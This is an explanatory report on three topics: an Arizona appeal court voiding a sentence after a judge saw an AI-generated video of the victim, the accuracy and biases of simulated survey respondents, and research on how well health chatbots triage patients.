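That sentence was 10½ years, according to the docket of the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) and the court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes at length. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* calls it a 10-year sentence, presumably rounding. Arizona's range for manslaughter is 7 to 21 years, but a judge can exceed the standard term of 10½ only if the state alleges aggravating factors, and here it had alleged none.

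Prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7, so Lang exceeded the prosecution's request by a year and a half. He was more lenient on a separate endangerment charge. Prosecutors wanted that sentence, of more than two years, to begin after the first one ended, but Lang let the two run concurrently. Horcasitas therefore faced less total time than the state had sought, as Law360 points out.

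### Why the appeal court ordered a new sentence

Horcasitas argued on appeal that a lifelike recreation had made imagined statements seem authoritative and authentic. His lawyer had not objected at the hearing, so the three appeal judges looked only for fundamental error, a harder standard for a defendant to meet. On 30 September 2026 they upheld the conviction, vacated the manslaughter sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. No Arizona court had previously ruled on using an AI depiction of a victim as victim impact evidence.

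The judges compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court case. Rose had killed a police officer, and the victim impact evidence included pictures of the officer's children at his grave. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court found those photographs close to the line between permissible and prejudicial. The appeal judges wrote that "the AI video crossed that line". The children had actually stood at the grave, whereas the video "does not reflect actual events" and presented thoughts that came, in the judges' words, from "the imaginings of the victim's sister".

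On this reasoning, the court can allow a good deal of emotion as long as it comes from something real. The judges did not object to the genuine footage in the same video, though it may have been just as moving.

The state's best reply was that the script was probably accurate. Wales was close to her brother Pelkey and believed he would have said these things, and the message was consistent with a statement Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read out at the hearing. This is decent evidence about Pelkey's character, but weaker evidence that he would have forgiven this man for this act, as the video portrayed him doing. If the written statement did show that he would have, Judge Lang had already heard it in Pelkey's own words.

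The finding that the video made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair" is more open to dispute. The judges conceded that they could not tell from the record precisely how the video had affected the sentence, though they had "no question it played a role". A message of forgiveness should, if anything, have helped Horcasitas, but seeing Pelkey apparently alive and generous could have made his death seem a greater loss, and so have justified a longer term. That could explain the extra year and a half, but the judge had also just listened to ten grieving people and might have imposed 10½ years without the video.

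The ruling is easier to defend on procedural grounds. A defendant can, at least in principle, challenge a relative's account of a victim, but Horcasitas could not challenge Pelkey's forgiveness because there was no act of forgiveness to examine. He also had little reason to ask the judge to disregard a message so kind to him.

### Why the disclaimer did not help

Everyone in the courtroom knew that the video was artificial. Lang praised it as AI, then almost immediately spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness".

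A disclaimer of this kind tells viewers whether the footage is real, but Lang needed to keep in mind whose opinion he was hearing. The opening lines that the court quoted addressed the picture and the voice but not who wrote the words. The likeness spoke those lines in the first person, then vouched for its own truthfulness. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from any other video at a sentencing. Lang probably knew who had written the script, but he still treated the sentiment as Pelkey's.

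The appeal judges wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim thought. If a sister says "my brother would have forgiven you", the listener hears her belief and can wonder how well she knew him and whether grief has affected her memory. If a video shows the brother saying "I forgive you", nothing prompts the listener to ask those questions. The judges concluded: "No disclaimer could cure that error."

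It is unclear how broadly that sentence in the ruling applies. The judges were writing about the likeness's claim to be a true representation of Pelkey, so another court might allow a video that made no such claim. In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, the technology lawyer Brown (2026) reads the ruling more broadly, as holding that disclosure does not fix the false attribution. That reading seems better, since a likeness that speaks as "I" attributes the words to the dead person whether or not it claims to be a true representation. The case offers little evidence about how people respond to labels, though, because it records only one judge's remarks from one afternoon.

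### The sister's defence

Wales says the family respects the ruling, but she has defended the video in interviews, and some of what she says has force.

She points out that she wrote the script herself, so a language model did not invent any of it. That does not answer the court's objection, which was that the video presented her words as her brother's. Nobody disputes that she may say them herself. She told Gault that "Chris's sentiment does not change" and that she is ready to read the same script aloud at the new hearing.

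She also stresses that no jury saw the video, which the family made only after the guilty verdict. That is a good reason for leaving the conviction alone, as the court did, but it matters less for the sentence, which the judge alone decided. Lawyers usually assume that a judge is better than a jury at setting aside improper material, and an appeal court might have assumed so here if Judge Lang had not said aloud that the video impressed him.

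According to Wales, Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, so a soundbite now misrepresents him. Wales uploaded that soundbite to YouTube herself. Bot Mutiny notes that the excerpts in the opinion refer to the video several times. Despite the miscount, her underlying point holds, because the video was a small part of a long hearing and much of the other material showed Pelkey in the same light. This is the strongest argument that the error was harmless, and the court answered it only briefly, saying that the video "played a role".

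Her last argument is that American courts also distrusted photographs at first, and took about 15 years and five landmark cases to accept them. The comparison is a fair warning against rejecting things because they are new. But doubts about a photograph concern how faithfully it records a scene, and better cameras and better testimony about how someone took the picture can reduce them. An invented speech doesn't record a real event, so a better model would make the likeness more convincing but no more accurate.

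Wales had some expert support in 2025. In *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, an essay reposted by Libertarian Guide, law professor and former federal judge Paul Cassell argued that courts should generally allow such statements, "subject to reasonable limitations". The Arizona ruling leaves little room for that view when the likeness speaks words the victim never said, but it would not obviously forbid using AI to clean up a recording the victim made.

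### A video made to move the judge

"Our goal was to make the judge cry," Wales said in an interview quoted in PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). She wanted to bring her brother to life and humanise him for someone who had never met him. There is nothing improper in that, and most victim impact statements have the same aim.

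If Wales had read the script aloud and shown the real footage alongside it, the judge would still have learnt everything she believed about her brother, seen his face and heard his voice. Any further effect the likeness had on the judge came from the false impression that Pelkey himself was speaking, and if it had none, the family did not need it. Wales's husband had warned that without the right script the result would be "flat and hokey". A video like that would probably have done no harm, but the success of this one gave Horcasitas his ground of appeal.

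The video did some good. Wales says it helped the family heal, and Law360 quotes a relative who "really needed to hear from Uncle Chris one last time". But the family could have had that comfort by watching the video at home or after the sentencing. Showing it to a sentencing judge is a different use case from showing it to mourners, because it required someone to rely on the video for a decision.

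Horcasitas was the first person harmed, because he received a sentence that a court has now found unfair. It is too early to say whether the video lengthened his time in prison, since even his own lawyers had proposed 7 years and he may receive 10½ again. Gault reports that Lang will also conduct the new hearing.

The repeat hearing is extra work for the courts and an unexpected burden for the family. Family members have spent five years in and out of courtrooms, and Wales will have to travel from New York to Arizona to make her statements again. In October 2026 the hearing had no firm date, and no outlet appears to have reported a further appeal or a new sentence since.

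A few days' notice might have prevented most of this. Lawyers for either side could have watched the video and asked the judge to decide beforehand whether to admit it. No official assessment would have prompted them to do so, because governments aim those assessments at companies and public bodies, not at families making their own videos.

### Rules of evidence for AI-generated material

A party offering AI-generated material at a trial must show that it is what the party claims, and the other side can object and call experts. Criminal Legal News describes a triple-homicide case in Washington state in which the defence wanted to show a bystander's blurry phone video that it had sharpened with AI software. The prosecution objected, and the judge held a hearing. The defence's expert, a film-maker, admitted that he did not know what videos the software was trained on or whether it used generative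 AI. In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced version.

The federal judiciary has considered a rule for machine output offered without an expert witness, such as a program's conclusion that two faces match. Under draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, this output, like an expert's opinion, would have to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the normal timetable, the rule could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. The committee responsible also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which it kept in reserve. Under that rule, a party with real grounds to suspect a fabrication could make the other side prove the item authentic.

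Neither draft would have applied to the Pelkey video. Federal rules bind only federal courts, although many states copy them, and apart from the rules on privilege, they do not apply at sentencing. A 2025 Associated Press report carried by News-Press NOW similarly described victim impact statements in Arizona as "outside the evidentiary phases" of a case. Gattuso said at the time that Arizona victims may give their statements in any digital format.

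The drafts also address problems that the Pelkey video didn't raise. Rule 707 concerns a machine's conclusions, and the video contained none. The deepfake rule concerns forgeries passed off as real, and the family had labelled its video as AI-generated.

The constitutional guarantee of due process still applies at sentencing. When the US Supreme Court allowed victim impact evidence in death-penalty cases, in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), it kept due process as a safeguard against evidence so prejudicial that it makes the proceeding fundamentally unfair. The Arizona judges used the same standard. It is flexible enough to cover technology nobody had in mind in 1991, but courts usually apply it after the harm has occurred, and a family planning a statement could not easily have worked out in advance what it forbids.

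Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) have called for national standards on AI-generated and AI-enhanced footage, and for training for judges and jurors, because courts treat video so differently. For now, the Horcasitas opinion, which the court published as precedent, guides trial judges in Arizona, but judges in other states can still admit a video like Pelkey's.

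## Simulated survey respondents in place of people

Some pollsters and researchers now prompt a language model to respond to a survey or an experiment as a given kind of person would, in place of thousands of people who could answer for themselves. Researchers call each simulated person a synthetic respondent and a set of them a silicon sample.

### A poll that interviewed nobody

The news site Axios covered a poll on maternal health that an organisation called Heartland Forward had commissioned. As 50+1's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* recounts, the headline figures were that 88% of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious problem, and that only 43.6% understand that the US rate is higher than in peer nations. Aaru, the company that ran the poll, had interviewed no Americans. Its respondents were software agents supplied with demographic and other data. Axios later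 added a note identifying Aaru as an "AI simulation research firm", according to Tangermann, in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*

Aaru had explained its method at the bottom of the release, but Axios repeated the percentages without the explanation, and a percentage from a silicon sample looks just like one from a survey. The results also gave readers little reason to check. Weatherby and Recht note in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that another finding in the story, that most people trust their doctors and nurses, looked ordinary.

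The percentages may be about right, but only a survey of real people could show that. The 43.6% figure seems the most doubtful, because a model trained on the mortality statistics has to estimate how many people haven't read them.

### From a profile to a percentage

In a typical prompt, used in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the researcher lists a person's age, sex, race, education, region and politics, and tells the model to predict how this specific person would answer a question, replying only with the letter of an option. The researcher runs the prompt once for each profile and counts the letters. In another version, the model gives a probability for each option. A digital twin is a more elaborate synthetic respondent that imitates one real person, whose past survey answers or interview transcript are included in the prompt.

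A survey of people can take months and cost thousands of dollars, while a simulation takes minutes and costs very little. Synthetic respondents also don't get tired or upset. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals to use them for questionnaires too long for most people, for small minorities who are hard to recruit, and for variants of ethically risky studies such as the Stanford prison experiment. Ipsos, Toluna and Qualtrics already sell synthetic respondents of some kind. Developers use the same technique to simulate users when testing chatbots, and some tools use a model to suggest how a product might harm its stakeholders.

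The idea became popular with *Out of One, Many* (2023), which has been cited more than 1,300 times. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, the characteristics of real people who had taken American surveys. In one of their three studies, they used 12 variables from a 2016 election survey and had the model predict each answer from the others. They measured how strongly each pair of variables, such as church attendance and vote, was related in the real data and in the simulated data. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) recalculated the correlation between these two sets of relationships as 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match.

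### Good averages, exaggerated groups

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues soon raised doubts in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They found that the opinions ChatGPT generated were, on average, similar to those of real Americans, but that analyzing how those opinions vary with people's characteristics would often lead to different conclusions than the same analysis of real responses.

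Chen and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds more widely. They took 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which tracks American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. For each question, they gave four models (two versions of Claude and two of Llama) the profiles of about 100 real respondents, then compared the simulated answers with those in the full surveys.

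The models came close to the overall split of opinion when they gave probabilities. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), the gap for the American questions was 0.011 to 0.023. It rose to 0.056 to 0.090 when the models had to pick a single answer, and to 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers to the world values questions.

The models did worse at predicting individuals. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar characteristics. The table was right 59% of the time on the American questions, and no model beat it. On the world values questions, it was right 39% of the time, against 28% for the best model. The comparison favors the table because it draws on thousands of real answers to the same question, which a company with a new question wouldn't have. Still, the result shows that synthetic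 respondents add little where good data already exist.

The findings about groups are more damaging. Chen and colleagues measured how far a person's group explains their answer, using a standard statistic:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups} + \text{variation within groups}}$$

The share of variation in answers explained by group is 0% if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 100% if group fully determines it. Among real Americans, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulated answers, they explained up to 67%. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

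A silicon sample can inflate this statistic by pushing groups too far apart or by making the members of each group too alike, and studies of other silicon samples have found both problems. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, notes that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's own test, which used digital twins, estimated public opinion poorly overall, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, the simulation also made some answers look nearly universal.

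These errors could easily mislead a marketing team or a ministry that wants to know which group holds an attitude most strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two larger models that Chen and colleagues tested, picked the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Some of these mistakes would matter little because the real groups barely differ, but others are more serious because the simulation shows a large gap where the real one is small. For example, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while simulated respondents differed by 74.

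None of the four models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But Sonnet stereotyped more than the smaller Claude model did, which is a reason not to count on improvement. Chen and colleagues also limit their conclusions to prompts that list demographic characteristics, and richer prompts can work better. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But each interview lasted two hours, so the method still requires a burdensome study.

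Simulation also tends to work best on questions that pollsters have already asked many times. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* points out that models can learn opinion about President Trump from thousands of published polls, but do far worse on new questions. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that synthetic polls were less accurate than real ones even on a familiar subject. In 14 races, they typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. That gap is modest for so few races, and Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

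### The same sample built 252 ways

Anyone who builds a silicon sample has to make choices that have little to do with the people being simulated, and some of these, such as the order of the answer options, should not affect the results at all. When Chen and colleagues reversed that order, about 10% of the two Claude models' answers to the American questions changed, compared with 1% to 3% when the same prompt was run again.

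Cummins varied four choices: the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, how much the prompt revealed about each person, and whether the questions came together or in separate prompts. This produced 252 versions of a silicon sample imitating the same 85 people, who had completed two questionnaires, one about whether people generally get what they deserve and one about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.26. In the silicon samples, the correlation ranged from -0.40 to 0.78. Depending on the setup, a researcher could have concluded that high scores on one questionnaire strongly predict high scores on the other, or that they predict low ones. The most accurate version gave 0.24, but raising its randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to -0.18.

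Part of this spread is noise, because 85 people is a small sample. When Cummins split the real participants into random halves, the two halves' correlations typically differed by 0.24, and the typical silicon sample was off by only slightly more, 0.26. But the setups that performed best were given little or no information about the participants, which suggests that their success was due more to luck than to good simulation.

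Cummins also reran the study by Argyle and colleagues with 500 of the survey's respondents and 66 setups. The match between the real and simulated patterns, originally 0.72, ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 among the 53 setups that gave usable results. Depending on the model and prompt, the match could therefore be as strong as in the original study or much weaker.

A setup chosen because it matches some real data may not match the rest. In the study of 85 people, Cummins chose the setup that best matched one half of them. It missed the true correlation by 0.003 in that half and by 0.381 in the other. The same procedure worked much better with the 500 election-survey respondents, so it may be sound with enough real people, but a setup that works for one question can still fail on another.

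### Predicting the results of experiments

Simulation may work better for experiments than for opinion polls. An experimenter shows two groups different versions of a text and compares their responses, so a model's errors cancel out if they are the same for both groups. Cummins describes a large test in which GPT-4's estimates for 476 effects from 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real results, although the estimates were generally too large.

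Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, extended this to group decisions. They recreated three foreign-policy experiments in which people had decided alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader. The human data came from 760 individuals and 771 groups. Each simulated participant was a copy of GPT-4o with a profile drawn from the original survey. The copies discussed the scenario in rounds, then each recorded a decision privately.

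In five of the six comparisons between human and simulated groups, the effect went in the same direction. Chance alone would produce at least five matches about one time in nine, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. One of the three experiments uses a famous problem, in which people choose riskier responses to an epidemic if they read about lives lost instead of lives saved. GPT-4o's training data may have included this result. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between people and models, only one of which tested the model on new scenarios.

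The simulation failed to predict who would respond most strongly to a change in the text. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of an experiment and a personal characteristic, using the participants who had decided alone. The human and simulated results agreed in 91 of them, but only because neither showed a clear effect. In the other 17, six clear effects appeared only among the people and eleven only in the simulation.

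### Planning a study or replacing it

Hullman and colleagues distinguish between using a simulation to plan a human study and using it to replace one. A planner can tolerate mistakes because real participants will later expose at least some of them. Mangoff's *Measure, generate or simulate?* gives a commercial example from the research firm Burke, which used synthetic respondents to cut 92 product ideas to a shortlist but did not trust them to pick the winner. In Burke's own validation study, the synthetic respondents were about 80% accurate but gave a different answer from the human data three times out of five.

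Using simulated respondents only for a pilot can still do harm. Researchers may never test a good idea on people if the simulation rejects it, and may waste their budget testing a bad one that it supports. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Simulations that produce significant results this often are a poor guide to which effects to test.

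Simulated respondents are safer to use for testing a draft questionnaire, because the accuracy of their answers hardly matters. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) has 50 simulated people answer a draft and then looks for questions that they interpret in different ways. One draft asked how often people had come across AI-generated content in the past month. Some simulated respondents answered "rarely" because they doubted that they could recognise it, which showed that the question mixed up exposure with the ability to detect it. A researcher can see and fix that flaw whether or not any real person would have reasoned the same way.

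Using synthetic answers as evidence about people is much harder to justify. According to Hullman and colleagues, it would be justified if the model had not seen the study's material, or similar material, in training and its errors did not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. High accuracy does not guarantee the second condition. In one demonstration they cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate that was off by about 30%, and intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so about 40% of the time. Errors distort the estimate when they vary with the characteristic under study, as when a model that exaggerates political differences is used to study those differences.

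### Correcting synthetic answers with real ones

Researchers can correct a silicon sample if they also ask some real people. Suppose that 10,000 synthetic respondents give 62% support for a policy. The researcher then puts the question to 500 real people, 54% of whom support it, and has the model simulate those same 500 people, which gives 61%. Among the people whose answers are known, the model has overstated support by 7 points, so the researcher takes 7 points off the large sample's result:

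$$62 + (54 - 61) = 55\%$$

In general, with *N* synthetic respondents and *n* real people, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j) + \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i)\right)$$

where *Y* is a real answer, *f* is the model's answer for a given profile, and the tilde marks the profiles in the large sample. The correction works on average even if the model is badly biased, as long as the real people come from the same population as the synthetic profiles and the model was not trained on their answers.

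Without the correction, the researcher might have published 62% with a margin of error of about one point, because 10,000 is a large sample. That margin would cover only the randomness in the model's answers. Increasing the sample to a million would shrink the margin but not the 7-point error. The researcher can detect that error only by using real people's answers, and would have to collect new ones for each new question.

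The 10,000 synthetic respondents contribute little. The same sum can be written as 54 + (62 - 61), which is the real result plus one point. The formula adds that point because the model predicts slightly less support among the 500 people than in the wider population. If the model predicts individuals poorly, this adjustment is mostly noise, so statisticians multiply it by a weight between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues found typical weights of 0.11 to 0.12 in their experiments, which would move the estimate here from 54% to 54.1%.

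The more strongly the model's answers correlate with those of the individuals it imitates, the fewer real people the method needs. With the best weight and a very large synthetic sample, *n* real people give the same precision as *n*/(1 - *r*²) would on their own, where *r* is that correlation.

| Correlation between real and synthetic answers | What 500 real people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 |
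| 0.4 | 595 |
| 0.7 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 |

The best of Cummins's 252 setups reached a correlation of 0.40 on one questionnaire and 0.22 on the other. Larger studies have found that simulated data can replace little human data. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 real ones made the sample as informative as at most 11,275 real ones. In another study, which started with 100 human responses, the gain was at most 14%. Better models should help, but people often answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how accurately any model can predict their answers.

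Applying the full correction without a weight can make estimates less accurate. If synthetic answers vary as much as real ones, the correction adds more noise than it removes whenever the correlation between the two is below 0.5. This may have happened to Zhu and colleagues. With a quarter of the human data, their average error was 0.100 with the full correction, 0.086 with the human answers alone and 0.085 with a tuned weight. They also tested samples that overrepresented some kinds of people, as real samples often do. In those samples, the adjustment reduced the error in only 41% of trials, and the human answers alone were more accurate on average.

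A 13% saving could still be worthwhile in a large medical study where each participant is expensive. For an ordinary opinion poll, interviewing a few dozen more people would usually be simpler.

### When nobody from the group took part

A correction for the whole population can leave a small group badly misrepresented. If the model overstates support among Pacific Islanders by 30 points, subtracting the 7-point average error still leaves their estimate 23 points too high, and a sample of 500 Americans may include too few Pacific Islanders to reveal the remaining error. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) describes an earlier Verasight test in which the average error for major demographic groups was about 8 points. On disapproval of Trump, the error was as high as 15 points for Black respondents and 30 for Pacific Islanders.

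Futurism describes a hypothetical presidential campaign that uses such data to shape its message to Black voters. The campaign might lose votes, but it chose the method and can change it. The voters would hear from a candidate who had misjudged what they care about, and if the candidate won, they might get policies based on the same mistake. The caricature may also match what the campaign already believes. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which models playing members of a group sounded more like what outsiders expect of that group than like its members.

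The example is hypothetical, and documented cases are hard to find. Few organisations may rely on silicon samples for important decisions, or those that do may not admit it. In Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, the Democratic pollster John Hagner said that if campaigns are using the technique, "people are keeping it incredibly quiet".

People affected by a simulated survey can't spot its wrong answers if they never knew about it, whereas some patients noticed errors that AI scribes had put in their notes. Real respondents can also show that a question makes no sense to them by refusing to answer or choosing "don't know". In Verasight's test, about 3% of real respondents chose "don't know", while the synthetic respondents almost never did.

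Ordinary surveys also neglect small groups, and sometimes the realistic alternative to a synthetic estimate is no estimate. That is the best argument for simulating hard-to-reach people, but there is usually little real data on them to check the results against. Cummins argues that a method without a reliable setup for typical research participants is even less likely to work for vulnerable ones. If a group's row in a table is left blank, readers can at least see that nobody asked its members, and someone may then do so. A researcher who wants to spare such a group a long questionnaire could ask some of its members a few of the questions and compare their answers with the simulated ones before publishing anything about the group.

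## Health chatbots tested on simulated patients

The intended benefit of health chatbots is medical advice for people who cannot easily see a doctor, such as those who fall ill at night, live far from a clinic or cannot pay for an appointment. About one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026). In a survey cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

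Clinicians use the word "triage" for deciding how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. When a chatbot gives this advice, no doctor reads it before the patient acts on it, whereas a doctor does read an AI scribe's draft. If the advice is too relaxed, the patient may stay at home with an emergency, and if it is too cautious, the patient makes an unnecessary trip and adds to crowding in the emergency department.

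Developers test health chatbots without real patients to find such errors before they can harm sick people. One increasingly common method uses a simulated user, a language model that plays the patient while the chatbot under test replies. Simulated users are closely related to synthetic survey respondents.

### What the usual tests leave out

Current models do very well on exam questions that test medical knowledge. But the question writer has already done much of a doctor's work by picking out the relevant facts and putting them in clinical language. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) call the distance between a patient's vague complaint and a problem a clinician can use the "preformulation gap". They cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based only on the referral letter and the patient's history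 matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

The paper's opening example is a message to ChatGPT that reads "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The reply recommended sips of fluid and bland food such as toast and bananas, then listed warning signs, and only at the end asked about other medical conditions. If the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, they may have diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill. But a patient who stopped reading after the food advice would not have seen the question or mentioned any of this. An exam question about the same patient would probably mention the missed injection.

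Written patient cases, or vignettes, test a chatbot's decisions as well as its knowledge. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 vignettes to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model chose correctly between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, for example, it advised evaluation within a day or two. When a relative or friend in a borderline case played down the symptoms, the tool's advice often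 changed, mostly towards less urgent care.

Results like these depend partly on how the tester asks the questions, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues about consumer health AI. Scores on written cases may therefore overstate or understate the danger. Written cases also supply all their facts at once, so they cannot show whether the chatbot would have asked for them.

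A conversation with a simulated patient can show that, because the facts come out turn by turn. But it doesn't include a real person who has to understand the advice, believe it and act on it. The simulated patient's realism is also limited by the model that generates its replies.

### A trial with 1,298 people

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test so far of whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. The full paper appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online to match the demographics of UK adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening haemorrhage (The Express Tribune, *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*). Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going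 to A&E.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3) or to a control group that could use any other method. Most of the control group used a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from Hua and colleagues and from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

| Who answered | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
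|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | about 56% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | about 44% |
| People using other methods | over 40% (search users) | no worse than with a model |

The fall in correctly identified conditions, from 95% for the models alone to under 35% for people using them, drew most of the attention. Choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient than naming the condition, because a patient who wrongly stays at home may die. The models alone got this choice wrong in more than 40% of cases, and accuracy was about 12 points lower when people used them. A developer who looked only at the 95% would have missed both problems.

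Bean and colleagues found that the conversations failed in three ways. Participants did not know which details the model needed. Small differences in wording produced very different answers. The replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis.

Science News describes two participants who were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and got the correct advice, which was to get help at once. The other described a "terrible headache" but didn't mention that it came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about. That participant got a reply suggesting a migraine and rest in a dark room.

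The participants weren't ill, which limits what the trial can show about patients. Someone with a real headache can answer a follow-up question that the scenario didn't cover, and has more reason to read the reply closely. But they may also be frightened or in too much pain to type much. The trial's results could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, but it did include human users, whom standard tests leave out. Bean and colleagues compared its results with those of standard tests and found that models that had done well on the tests did much worse with people.

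### Newer models still advise before they ask

Far stronger models have since replaced the three tested, which were current in late 2024. Nobody appears to have published a randomised repeat with 2026 models. More medical knowledge would not help models name conditions much better, since the old ones already scored 95% when they had the facts. Newer models could do better by getting those facts from people.

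In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen to approximate the companies' consumer chatbots, on four cases in which the patient's first message is vague and the danger emerges later. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For a sore leg that turned out to be a possible blood clot, all three models began with advice for a strained muscle. The models did better when the opening message sounded alarming, as with "chest hurt".

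A short instruction changed this by telling the models to ask the few questions most likely to affect urgency, correct risky plans and end with a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. Self-care advice fell from 9 of 12 first replies to none, and summaries appeared in 10 of 12 conversations, up from none. But in the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, even with the instruction. The deployer can therefore fix the order of the conversation with little effort, but can't be sure that the chatbot will ask the question that matters. The test used four hand-picked cases, each run once per model and condition, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

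### Advice that leaves something out

Good questions help little if the advice that follows is unsafe. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested the advice separately. They took real questions that primary-care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. The benchmark has 100 such cases in ten specialties, plus 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the answer.

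The team listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving an action rated 7 or higher out of a plan is an error of omission, and including one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the extreme rating.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion, and the doctor asked whether she could continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and protective medication.

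In the latest results, which include tests from May and June 2026, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. Four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Performance also fell on the variants, which changed details that should have made no difference.

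Wu and colleagues compared the chatbots with a plan to do nothing, which carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model tested. A chatbot that errs in 10% of cases could therefore still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise get no advice. But the control group in the Oxford trial suggests that many people without a chatbot would search the web rather than do nothing.

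These are rates of potential harm on selected cases, and nobody followed any patients. The share due to omission may also be too high, because the grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Even so, omissions are as hard to spot in a chatbot's answer as in a scribe's note, and a patient is less able than a doctor to notice one.

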